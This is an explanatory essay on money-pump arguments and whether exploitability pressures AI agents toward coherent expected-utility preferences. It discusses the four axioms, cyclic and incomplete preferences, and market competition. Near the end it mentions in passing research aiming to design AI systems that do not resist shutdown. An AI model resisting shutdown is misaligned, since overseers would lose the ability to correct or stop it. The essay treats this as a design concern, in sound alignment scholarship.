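# Which Preferences Exploitation Can Force into Coherence

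## Preferences, money pumps and the case for expecting coherent AI agents

A money pump is a sequence of choices, known in advance, through which an agent's own preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists have used the device since the 1950s to argue that rational preferences must have a certain structure. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used it to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) would behave. He argued that if disorderly preferences make an agent lose money, time or energy, then a sufficiently capable AI should come to have orderly ones, so people could know something about its behaviour before building it. Much of the later debate about what advanced AI agents will be like starts from this argument, and much of the disagreement is about how much it establishes.

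### Preferences, prospects and the four axioms

*Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a working definition on which to prefer A to B is, roughly, to take A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. For AI systems, Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, interprets preferences behaviourally, so that a system prefers A to B if it is disposed to choose A when it could have either. An agent that is indifferent between two apples ranks each at least as high as the other, and will prefer one if a cent is added to it. But an agent may also lack a preference between two very different things, such as two careers, and still lack one after one of them is slightly improved. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

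Agents have preferences over outcomes and prospects. An outcome is a description of how things turn out. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires the description to capture everything the agent cares about, which leaves room for dispute about whether "an apple" and "an apple the agent had to buy back" are the same outcome. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes. In Bales's example, leaving the umbrella at home is a prospect with a 0.2 probability of staying dry and a 0.8 probability of getting wet.

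Expected utility theory ranks prospects by a weighted sum. Each outcome o gets a number u(o), its utility, and the expected utility of a prospect with outcomes o₁ to oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

If staying dry with free hands has utility 10, getting wet 0, and staying dry while carrying an umbrella 7, then leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 2 and taking it has 7. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

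The usual argument that an agent's preferences should fit this formula relies on four axioms. Below, A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B means that it prefers A to B, and pA + (1−p)C is a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Both p and q are strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both | Between an apple and an orange, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
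| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | An agent that ranks apples at least as high as pears, and pears at least as high as quinces, ranks apples at least as high as quinces |
| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and p | An agent that prefers an apple to a pear also prefers a coin flip between an apple and a quince to a coin flip between a pear and a quince |
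| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C for some p and q | An agent that prefers an apple to a pear, and a pear to a bee sting, will give up the pear for an apple with a tiny enough risk of a sting, but not for one with a large enough risk |

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. Such an agent is coherent in the sense used in the rest of this discussion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as on a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage, and later Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, extended the result to cases like a horse race, where the agent has to form its own probabilities.

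The theorem concerns how an agent can be described, and the agent need not contain a number called "utility". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, illustrates this in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and never meets a case in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as they fit $590,000, and he may find the idea of such a price repugnant. The theorem also does not favour any particular values, so a coherent agent could want nothing except quinces.

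More important here, the theorem is conditional. It tells us what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, and gives no reason why any agent should. Someone who breaks an axiom has, as far as the theorem goes, merely broken an axiom. Omohundro saw the gap. In a talk at the Singularity Summit in September 2007, Omohundro (2007) conceded that it is hard to argue that an AI system which "evolved in some complicated way" must obey a list of axioms, and thought it much stronger to show that disobedience has a cost. Money pumps are supposed to supply the cost. They are separate arguments, one for each axiom, and their success does not follow from anything von Neumann and Morgenstern proved. (The common phrase "coherence theorems" blurs the two, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that, strictly speaking, there are no such theorems.)

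### The fruit pump

The best-known money pump works against cyclic preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates it with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent will pay one cent for any swap it regards as an improvement, and starts with an apple and a dollar.

A trader offers the agent a quince for its apple and one cent. The agent prefers quinces to apples, so it accepts and has 99 cents left. The trader then offers a pear for the quince and a cent, and the agent accepts again, which leaves it with 98 cents. Finally, the trader offers the original apple for the pear and a cent. The agent accepts, and now has the apple it began with and 97 cents. Each round costs the agent three cents, so after thirty-three rounds it has the apple and one cent left.

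The agent followed a dominated strategy, a plan that is worse than some other available plan in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. It could have refused every offer and kept both the apple and the dollar. Gustafsson argues that an agent with these preferences would still pay for swaps if the price were low enough, because anyone who really prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, though perhaps a tiny one. The loss need not be in money either. Yudkowsky describes a trader called Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. Because her exchange rates are inconsistent, she ends with one orange and only five apples.

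As it stands, though, the fruit pump works only on an agent that treats each offer as the last. An agent that knows the whole sequence can reason backwards. Once it held the pear, it would swap it for the apple, so accepting the pear means ending up with the apple, and it prefers the quince it already has. It therefore avoids exploitation by stopping after one trade, having paid one cent for a fruit it likes better than the one it started with.

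Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The trader first offers to go away for a cent. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer a pear for the apple, and if the agent refuses that too, a quince for the apple. The agent reasons backwards, as it did to avoid the simple pump. It sees that it would accept the quince at the last step, so at the middle step it would be choosing between a pear and a quince, and would take the pear. Its first choice is therefore between a pear and keeping the apple for a cent. It prefers the apple even at that price, so it pays. It could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers, but its preferences would have led it to accept a later one.

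Violations of independence seem equally exploitable. Most people asked to choose between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million take the certain million. Most people asked to choose between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million take the 45% chance. No utility function fits both choices. If u($0) = 0, the first requires u($1 million) > 0.9 u($5 million), while the second requires 0.45 u($5 million) > 0.5 u($1 million), which is the same inequality reversed. This is an adapted form of the Allais paradox, and Yudkowsky uses a switch and a coin to show how an agent with these preferences loses money. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent gets the certain million if the switch is at A and the 90% gamble if it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the agent is choosing between the 50% and 45% chances, so it pays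 a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the agent faces the original choice and pays another cent to move the switch back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, it loses one cent if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, even when those agents know in advance what they face. He does not claim to have one for continuity. The best available argument there shows that an agent that violates continuity will pay a fixed price, such as a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation because no loss is guaranteed.

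### Irrational, exploitable, selected against

People who discuss the fruit pump tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the agent's preferences are irrational, that somebody could exploit the agent, and that agents of this kind will disappear.

Gustafsson's argument is about which preferences are irrational. It relies on the idea that there is no rational luck: if a set of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. On that view, it doesn't matter whether the agent ever meets a trader who could exploit it. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still have no reason to expect any particular agent, human or artificial,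 to change its preferences.

Exploitability is a disposition, like fragility. A glass in a padded box is still fragile, and an agent with cyclic preferences over fruit is still exploitable on an island without fruit. The agent is exploitable because it would be exploited if it received the right offers in the right order. That is a fact about the structure of its preferences, and it holds whether or not one thinks rationality forbids them.

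The claim about selection is a causal claim about what some process will do to agents over time, so the details of the process matter a great deal. Omohundro describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Natural selection had left this harmful flaw in place because shiny bumpers were not part of the environment in which the bird's ancestors bred. Evolution removes weaknesses only in situations that actually occur. The size of the harm matters too. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that people are not expected utility maximisers and do fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but do not generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. Although people are exploitable in theory, they are exploited only modestly in practice,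 so there is little pressure to remove the weakness.

The AI Impacts page, written mainly by Katja Grace, lists four conditions for exploitability to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it arises from how thousands of unwritten preferences relate to each other. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to treat it as a priority. The prospect of loss must lead the agent to become more consistent, rather than to conclude that losing the money was fine because every step was an improvement. Finally, the agent must be able to change its own preferences. Similar conditions apply if the change comes from outside, for example from the agent's developers. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, other things being equal, but that for all anyone knows it may often be too weak to matter.

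### The argument applied to AI

Omohundro tries to connect exploitability to selection. He argues that pursuing any goal takes physical resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up these resources with no benefit in the agent's own view, and his standard case is cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles until it runs out of petrol, even if no trader exploits it.

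Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, also grants that markets and evolution act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. But he argues that a system that examines and rewrites its own design can consider every weakness it might have and remove it in advance, provided this doesn't take too many resources. In the limit, this process would produce the rational agent of economics textbooks. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, therefore predicted that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, whatever their original design.

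This is an ingenious answer to the problem of the bird, but it depends heavily on how the self-improving system regards losses that have not happened. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out that an expected utility maximiser would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that is not yet one has no reason to agree. They add that such an agent might think becoming a maximiser is worse than suffering the losses. A maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out, so an agent with a limited understanding of its own values could permanently lose some of them by writing the function down too early.

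Bales has given the argument its clearest form. Adapted slightly, it runs as follows.

1. For each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it is open to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not be open to such trades, because developers will invest heavily in making them competent and exploitability undermines competence.
3. An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.
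4. Therefore sufficiently capable AI systems will behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

The steps are valid, and the third is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Bales rejects the first premise as stated, because of the continuity condition, but thinks that more modest versions of the argument may survive. Completeness, the requirement that all outcomes be comparable, is also disputed. Omohundro (2007) acknowledged in a talk that the theorem needs it and defended it briefly, saying that the system may face a choice between any two outcomes, and then "It has to make a choice!" The second premise is the claim about selection. Bales adds that knowing the conclusion must help us to predict what AI systems will do. Some critics doubt that it does, arguing that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

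Yudkowsky's version is more guarded than this summary. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* requires only that some process is improving the agent and that particular losses show up as problems. The agent need not value consistency or know the axioms. An agent that has paid $150 for three taxi rides and is back in Berkeley may notice the waste. If it does not, its programmers may, or a training process may reward versions that did not take the rides. Optimisation that is strong and general enough should therefore remove any behaviour that is plainly worse than an alternative that takes little computation to find. Perfect coherence would take more computation than any real agent can manage, so Yudkowsky concludes only that highly optimised agents will appear coherent to humans, who will not be able to name a large inconsistency in advance. Any inconsistency simple enough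 for us to predict is also easy enough for the agent to eliminate.

Yudkowsky himself gives substantial caveats to this argument. Some kind of optimisation might produce a very capable agent yet reliably overlook a particular form of incoherence, though the agent's own self-improvement would have to overlook it too, or the agent would repair itself. Some incoherences may do the agent no harm, so removing them would not be worth even a tiny amount of computing power. The argument probably doesn't apply to some of the very many possible designs for a mind. Developers might also obtain a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware while preventing it from modifying itself. He advises against any plan for safe AI that depends on advanced agents being coherent.

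Yudkowsky leaves open which incoherences optimisation would miss, but the money pumps offer a clue. In each of them, someone holds the quince or controls the switch, and can give the agent what it wants in return for something it will give up. Omohundro's driver can go round in circles without a trader, but only if roads connect the three cities. The thesis examined here is that exploitation puts pressure only on preferences over tradeable outcomes, meaning states that someone can offer, deliver or withhold in exchange for something. Four kinds of preference are suspected exceptions to the argument for coherence: incomplete preferences, preferences about how an outcome comes about, deontological constraints (prohibitions on a kind of act that hold even when the act would bring better results), and preferences over states that nobody can trade.

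## What an exploiter needs

Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a story that goes back to the 1955 paper in which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced the money-pump argument. A candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The dean can also write contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate one to the assistant one, because each step up in rank is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The dean has heard about these preferences from "a little birdie". He charges her $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to swap that for the associate one, and $20 to swap that for the full one. She ends up with her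 original contract and $60 less.

Besides the candidate's cyclic preferences, the scheme requires that she can exchange one contract for another, cares about the money she pays with, and keeps dealing with the dean. The dean must have the authority to issue all three contracts, know what she prefers, and want her cash. If any of these conditions fails, the money pump stops, even though her preferences are still cyclic.

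### Taking the pump apart

Suppose the university forbids promotions in the year of appointment. The candidate can still pay $20 to move from the full professorship to the assistant one, but the dean cannot sell her the next step, because it goes up in rank. She ends up with a post she prefers at a price she was willing to pay, so she has made an ordinary purchase. She loses only if the trades bring her back to something she could have kept. Gustafsson explicitly assumes that the whole sequence of trades is possible, and he calls this a substantial assumption because some outcomes may never occur in the required order.

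Sometimes an exploiter cannot offer the choice that the pump requires. The philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then look cowardly. The option Maurice prefers to Rome is staying at home when the alternative is Rome. No one can offer him a choice between that option and mountaineering, because offering mountaineering changes the alternatives. Gustafsson answers that Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice but not about the list of alternatives itself, and that someone could offer him a choice between mountaineering and a stay at home that involves no cowardice. If he would still choose mountaineering, his preferences form a cycle and the pump works, and if he would not, there is no cycle to exploit.

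An exploiter also needs a currency that the victim cares about. It need not be money; Alice, for example, lost apples. But if the dean charged the candidate last year's calendars, which she was about to throw away, she could go round the three contracts repeatedly and be no worse off.

An exploiter must also be able to supply what it offers. If the provost has to approve associate professorships and refuses to, the dean can take only one payment. Bales gives the example of an AI system whose preferences about a rare mineral can be exploited only by someone with access to the mineral. The same requirement applies to Gustafsson's repaired pump, in which the victim pays at the start to make the trader go away. The later swaps never take place, but the victim pays only because it expects them to be offered, and the argument requires it to know what decisions lie ahead. A trader who could not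 deliver would have to deceive the victim, and deception can be used to exploit anyone, whatever their preferences.

If nobody told the dean the candidate's preferences, he would have to discover them by experiment. That is easy with three contracts, because there are only six possible swaps and the candidate will pay for three of them. With 1,000 possible posts, there are 499,500 pairs to compare and perhaps only one cycle among them. The dean must also want the money more than he wants to fill the post, or he will not risk losing a good candidate for $60. Gustafsson does not allow the exploiter to know anything about what will happen that the agent does not, because losing money to someone better informed need not show that anything is wrong with one's preferences. Bales notes that an adversary might get hold of an AI system's source code, which could make some kinds of exploitation more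 likely, but he leaves open how much this would change.

Finally, the candidate can leave. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) recalls two proposals of this kind. Frederic Schick suggested that the victim would realize what was happening after a trade or two and refuse the next one, and Edward McClennen that she could resolve in advance not to enter any series of trades that would cost her money. If she leaves after the first swap, the dean has made $20 and committed his university to paying her an extra $1,000 a year. Gustafsson objects that her preferences should already take account of everything she cares about, so it is irrational for her to turn down a trade that she prefers, all things considered, to make. He may be right, but even an irrational refusal would keep her from going broke, so a prediction of what she will do has to allow for it.

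Leaving works less well against several exploiters. If three deans at different universities each offer her one attractive swap, years apart, she has to remember the earlier trades and notice the pattern. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a forum post, offers some guesses about why clear cases are hard to find: the conditions may be too specific, the gains may be too small to bother with, or people may tell a would-be pumper to go away. Each guess corresponds to one of the dean's requirements, but nobody has measured which matters most.

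### Money as a measuring stick

The need for a currency is more fundamental than the other conditions, because it affects what it means to attribute preferences to an agent at all. Arguments for coherence generally assume that the agent would rather have more of some resource. We then infer its preferences over everything else from how much of that resource it will spend to get from one state to another. For example, the hospital administrator in the previous section never stated what a life was worth to him, but his budget decisions implied a price.

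Let p(X→Y) be the most that an agent in state X will pay to move to state Y. The number is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Here are the prices for the candidate and for a colleague with coherent preferences.

| Swap | Candidate | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Full → assistant professorship | $20 | $20 |
| Assistant → associate professorship | $20 | $20 |
| Associate → full professorship | $20 | −$40 |
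| Sum around the loop | $60 | $0 |

If the prices around a loop add up to more than zero, a trader can charge slightly less than the agent's maximum at each step, return the agent to where it began and keep the money. If every loop adds up to zero, the prices fit a utility function. For the colleague, we can set u(full) = 0, u(assistant) = 20 and u(associate) = 40, and the most she will pay for any swap is the difference between the two numbers, whichever route she takes. (This assumes that a dollar matters equally to her however many she has.) A loop can also add up to less than zero. Someone who wants $5 to swap the full professorship for the associate one, and $5 to swap it back, has a loop that adds up to −$10. No trader can make money from her, but no utility function fits her prices. Preferential gaps can produce this pattern.

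The same method extends to risk. If an agent will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it rains, it is treating rain as 30% likely. The method also works with more than one resource. Suppose someone pays $10 to save an hour on Monday, then spends an hour to save $5 on Tuesday. She ends up with the same amount of time and $5 less. If she had spent the money and saved no time, we could not have called it waste without knowing what else she got for it. The test is whether her strategy was dominated once every resource is counted.

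All of this assumes that the agent consistently prefers more of the resource to less. If the candidate sometimes preferred having $99 to having $100, she would not count the dean's fee as a loss, and her payments would not reveal what she thought of the contracts. The arguments therefore take this one coherent preference as given and use it to constrain the agent's other preferences.

Omohundro's claim that every goal takes physical resources is in effect an argument that there is always some resource in which to measure an agent's losses. The argument is good for agents with large goals and limited means. But an agent that wants money only for what it can buy does not mind losing money it would never have spent. If its budget expires at midnight, for example, it has no reason to keep money it cannot use before then.

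Suppose Omohundro's driver, who has cyclic preferences over three cities, has free petrol, a car that never wears out and unlimited time. She can circle the bay for ever, and each leg of the trip takes her somewhere she would rather be. It is hard to say what she has lost, unless she also values settling somewhere, in which case settling is a resource she gives up by driving, just as petrol normally is.

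Without a resource, the agent can have cyclic preferences and suffer no guaranteed loss, so exploitation gives it no reason to make them coherent. An observer also learns much less about what the agent wants. When a person takes an apple and leaves an orange, she may prefer the apple, or she may be indifferent and have picked one at random. If she pays a cent for the apple, we can rule out indifference, and the most she would pay measures how strong her preference is. Even an agent that values money can have preferences that money doesn't measure, if they concern states that no one can sell.

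### Hypothetical exploiters and natural ones

If a pump needs all this, an agent may never meet one. Bales concludes that there is no benefit in being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation. An AI system may have preferences that a suitable trader could exploit for money, but these harm the system only if other agents learn of them, want to take advantage of them and can do so. Immunity might therefore be very valuable or almost worthless, depending on where the system operates.

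Philosophers noticed long ago that exploiters are rare and can be avoided, and most concluded that money pumps were never about money. Discussing Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss, David Lewis remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can refuse to do business with them anyway. He thought vulnerability to a Dutch book matters because it reveals two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Gustafsson's argument in a 2013 article needs no exploiter. An agent with cyclic preferences over three options must choose one of them, once, and whichever it chooses, it prefers another.

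Levy replies that a person's preferences between pairs of options need not settle what she prefers when all three are available. Offered Rome, the mountains and home together, Maurice can happily choose Rome because the trip looks cultured rather than cowardly. Someone could also choose at random. This dispute is about whether cyclic preferences are irrational. Whichever side is right, the argument that competence will drive out cycles still needs repeated payments, and without an exploiter there are none.

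A better reply is that an agent can end up making the same payments without an exploiter. Events can present her with the same choices in the same order, even if nobody knows her preferences or wants her money. Suppose the candidate never meets the dean, but posts fall vacant at various universities and each move costs her $20 in removal fees. If an assistant professorship comes up, then an associate one, then her old job, she will take all three moves and be $60 poorer.

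Bales accepts this but thinks it supports only a limited immunity, covering the sequences that are likely to occur naturally. Suppose there are 1,000 possible posts, the candidate's three favourites form a cycle, and vacancies arise one at a time, at random from among the 999 posts she does not hold. Once she has one of her favourites, each move takes 999 vacancies on average, so a full round takes about 3,000, whereas the dean can lead her round with three offers. If these three posts are the only ones, chance takes her round in six vacancies on average, and she might well want to do something about her preferences. Natural events thus give an agent reason to revise the cycles she runs into often. Justifying immunity to every possible pump requires an adversary who can search for a weak point in her preferences and arrange events to exploit it.

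But an adversary that capable has other options. Bales points out that exploitation in real life rarely works through the structure of anyone's preferences. Employers use economic power or, in extreme cases, violence. Fraudsters supply false information. Investors profit from understanding the stock market better than the people they trade with, and states threaten military intervention. All of these methods work on an agent that satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory. The dean could take $60 from the candidate's coherent colleague by threatening to withdraw her contract, by lying about the salary, or by selling her a post that he knows the university is about to abolish. An AI system that made its preferences coherent to protect itself would block only one of several kinds of exploitation.

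Bales does not deny that the protection has some value, as long as exploitation is a practical possibility and the exploiter might not switch to another method, such as threats or lies. An exploiter needs power to make threats and has to be believed for its lies to work. Coherent preferences might be a real defence against a weak but patient adversary who could only offer trades.

### When exploiters compete

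The economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argue in *Safety in Markets* (2007) that an incoherent agent is safer in a busy market full of people looking for a profit. They prove that in a competitive economy, no consumer of the kind they study makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with.

Their consumers' preferences may change from one period to the next, and the consumers may be right or wrong about how they will behave later. The preferences must be time-separable, which means roughly that the value of eating well on Tuesday does not depend on what one ate on Monday. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through an example with three days. Writing c₁, c₂ and c₃ for consumption on each day, the consumer's utility on the first day is

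ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

but on the second day it is

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

On day one she gives days two and three equal weight. On day two she gives day three only half as much weight as day two. She is also naive, because on day one she expects to keep weighting the two days equally.

She starts with 3 units of consumption for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. A trader with no rivals offers her the cheapest bundle she will accept in exchange, and does the same on the second day.

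| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the trade on day one | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the trade on day two | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

On day one she wants to even out the last two days, and gives up about 0.17 units in total to do so. On day two she wants to shift consumption back to the present, and gives up another 0.16. She ends with less on every day than she had at the start. When traders compete for her business, they offer better prices, until she can exchange a unit on one day for a unit on another. She then moves half a unit from day two to day three, and moves it back the next day. The trades achieve nothing, but they cost her nothing either. (A consumer who foresees her own change of mind keeps her 3, 2 and 1 even when she faces a single trader.)

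Laibson explains the intuition with apples. If you believe that eating an apple will save your life, you may value one at $10 million, but you will pay the same as everyone else, because any seller who asked for more would lose your business. If you mistakenly believe that only apples from Laibson's farm will save you, and he knows it, he can charge you far more.

If competition prevents trades that predictably impoverish people, the rarity of such trades is weak evidence about people's preferences. This undermines an argument economists sometimes make, that preferences leading to these trades must be rare because the trades are rare. The result also weakens the case that markets select against such preferences, since a competitive market will not bankrupt the consumers who hold them through money pumps.

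The theorem covers preferences that are orderly within each day and conflict only between days, so it does not apply to the candidate, whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment. Rival deans might bid the fee for a swap down to nothing and let her go round for free, but that is a conjecture, and it is unclear whether the market would reach an equilibrium if she never settles on a contract. Even for preferences that change over time, Gabrieli and Ghosal show that a competitive equilibrium can fail to exist. The proof also relies on time-separability, although *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* proposes a different condition that would protect consumers instead. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make money pumps plausible for agents who are wrong about their own future behaviour. The naive consumer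 above would pay the transaction cost twice, once to move the half unit and once to move it back.

A consumer can escape the pump and still end up worse off. Laibson gives a second consumer, with the same changing preferences, 2.5 units for day one, 2 for day two and 1.5 for day three. She foresees that tomorrow she will divide whatever is left so that day two gets twice as much as day three. She therefore consumes more today, and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. Nobody has pumped her, since she has gained on day one and the total is still 6. But by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off if the market had been closed.

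Competition also fails to protect people who lack information. Laibson calculated that ink for a $29.99 printer would cost $2,400 over four years of recommended use, and he cites a finding that only 3% of printer buyers knew the price of ink per page when they bought. Firms that compete fiercely on printer prices have little reason to draw attention to the cost of ink. In 80 eBay auctions that Hossain and Morgan ran, items with free shipping brought in $7.54, while items with a $3.99 shipping charge brought in $10.14 including the charge. A buyer with coherent preferences would also have lost money if they overlooked the shipping charge.

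Laibson and Yariv's consumers are people in a model economy, so any lesson for AI agents is an inference. An AI agent that buys common goods from many sellers would probably get some of the same protection, at least if its preferences were inconsistent only over time. It would get less if it depended on one supplier or platform, which could set prices as Laibson's single trader does. Small fees could also add up quickly for software that makes thousands of trades a day. And if only one adversary had read the agent's code, competition would not help much even in a crowded market, because the other sellers would not know what to undercut.

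## Incomplete preferences and the money pump for completeness

The dean could charge the candidate because, at every step, she preferred the contract he was offering to the one she held. But an agent may neither prefer one of two options to the other nor be indifferent between them. Completeness, the first of the four axioms, rules this out. It matters for AI safety whether exploitation gives an agent any reason to satisfy completeness, because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down.

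### Ties and gaps

Omohundro briefly defended completeness by arguing that a system facing two outcomes has to choose one. Thornley replies that a choice does not reveal a ranking. An agent that flips a coin between X and Y may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap, meaning that it ranks neither at least as high as the other. It lacks a strict preference in both cases, so we cannot tell from one choice whether it is indifferent or has a gap.

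Thornley's test for telling indifference from a preferential gap is to sweeten one option slightly, as by adding a cent to one of the two apples earlier. If the agent then prefers the sweetened option, whichever one we sweeten, it was indifferent. If it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none when the egg comes with a dollar, it has a preferential gap. Taking a dollar away works equally well as a test. A large enough sum may create a preference, but the definition doesn't require that any sum would.

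In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson observes that completeness would hardly matter without some practical difference between gaps and ties. An agent that satisfies all four axioms would be no easier to exploit if we relabelled its ties as gaps. He therefore treats insensitivity to some small losses as part of what a gap is. He also assumes that this insensitivity applies to both options. If the agent remains perplexed about the egg and the album when one is made slightly worse, it should also remain perplexed when the other is made slightly worse instead.

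An agent has a gap between two options if, on comparing them, it would rank neither at least as high as the other. A pair the agent hasn't yet compared need not be a gap, because for Gustafsson a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way on comparing them. An agent can therefore have complete preferences without having considered every pair, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. Inactivity isn't a sign of incompleteness either. Thornley points out that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete.

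An agent with a gap between two options may keep the one it has, like the person in the previous section who wanted $5 for a swap in either direction. But the agent is also permitted to swap without being paid, or even at a small loss, and the money pump for completeness relies on this.

### A pump that permits a loss

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the pump in 1997. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar less A⁻. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with the egg and knows that it faces at most two choices:

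1. It can keep A or go on.
2. If it goes on, it can take B or A⁻.

The agent can go on to the second choice without acting against its preferences, since doing so can lead to the album, which it does not rank below the egg. It can then take A⁻, the egg minus a dollar, since it does not rank A⁻ below the album. But if it does both, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less than if it had kept the egg at the start. It has followed a dominated strategy, though neither choice went against its preferences.

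But the agent doesn't have to do this, since it could keep the egg or take the album without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and non-forcing if the agent may go along but at some step need not. His repaired fruit pump is forcing, because the agent always prefers the option that leads to its loss. The egg pump is non-forcing, and he thinks pumps of this kind make poor exploitation schemes. The agent might stop at the album, and then the trader has only swapped an album for an egg, which the trader may not have wanted to do.

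A trader who is content to hold either item could still profit from an agent that settles every gap by tossing a coin. He offers the album for the egg whenever the agent has the egg, and the egg in exchange for the album plus a dollar whenever it has the album. The agent accepts half of these offers, so a round trip takes four offers on average and costs the agent a dollar. After 400 offers it will have lost about $100. A loss isn't guaranteed in any particular round, but it becomes almost certain over enough rounds. How much a gap costs therefore depends on how the agent chooses when its preferences don't determine a choice.

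### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps should follow a policy of never choosing anything it strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg, it will not accept the egg less a dollar, so it keeps the album. This does not go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg less a dollar to the album. The patient trader can get the agent to make one free swap but gets no money from it.

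According to Thornley, this policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will face, and that it can reason backwards from its later choices to its earlier ones.

Suppose the agent can keep A or go on to a choice between B and C, and it goes on. The policy could require it to act against a preference only by forbidding the option it prefers. Suppose the agent prefers B to C, but the policy forbids B because the agent prefers A to B. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C. An agent that knew that going on led only to options worse than A, and could reason backwards, would have kept A at the start. The policy therefore never requires such an agent to act against its preferences.

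The same reasoning applies when the second choice has more options. The agent goes on to that choice only if at least one of its options is not worse than A. Among the options that are not worse than A, the agent can pick one to which it prefers none of the others. It cannot prefer a forbidden option to its pick either. Forbidden options are worse than A, so if it preferred one to its pick, the pick would also be worse than A by transitivity, which contradicts how it was chosen.

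The assumption about known trades is demanding. A comment on *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a forum post that responds to Thornley, gives the example of someone who turns down her first suitor and finds every later one worse. The policy forbids her to marry any of the later suitors. If she would rather marry one of them than stay single, then staying single is also worse than marrying the first suitor, so the policy forbids every option she has left. She would have accepted the first suitor if she had known who was coming.

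Thornley answers that a loss due to ignorance need not show a defect in an agent's preferences. That is fair in an argument about rationality, but weaker in a prediction about AI agents, which will often not know what offers are coming. Thornley later said he had become less convinced that the assumption is reasonable for predicting what advanced AI agents will do. The original pump still fails against an ignorant agent, though, because an agent that gives up the egg without expecting a second offer can refuse to buy it back for a dollar.

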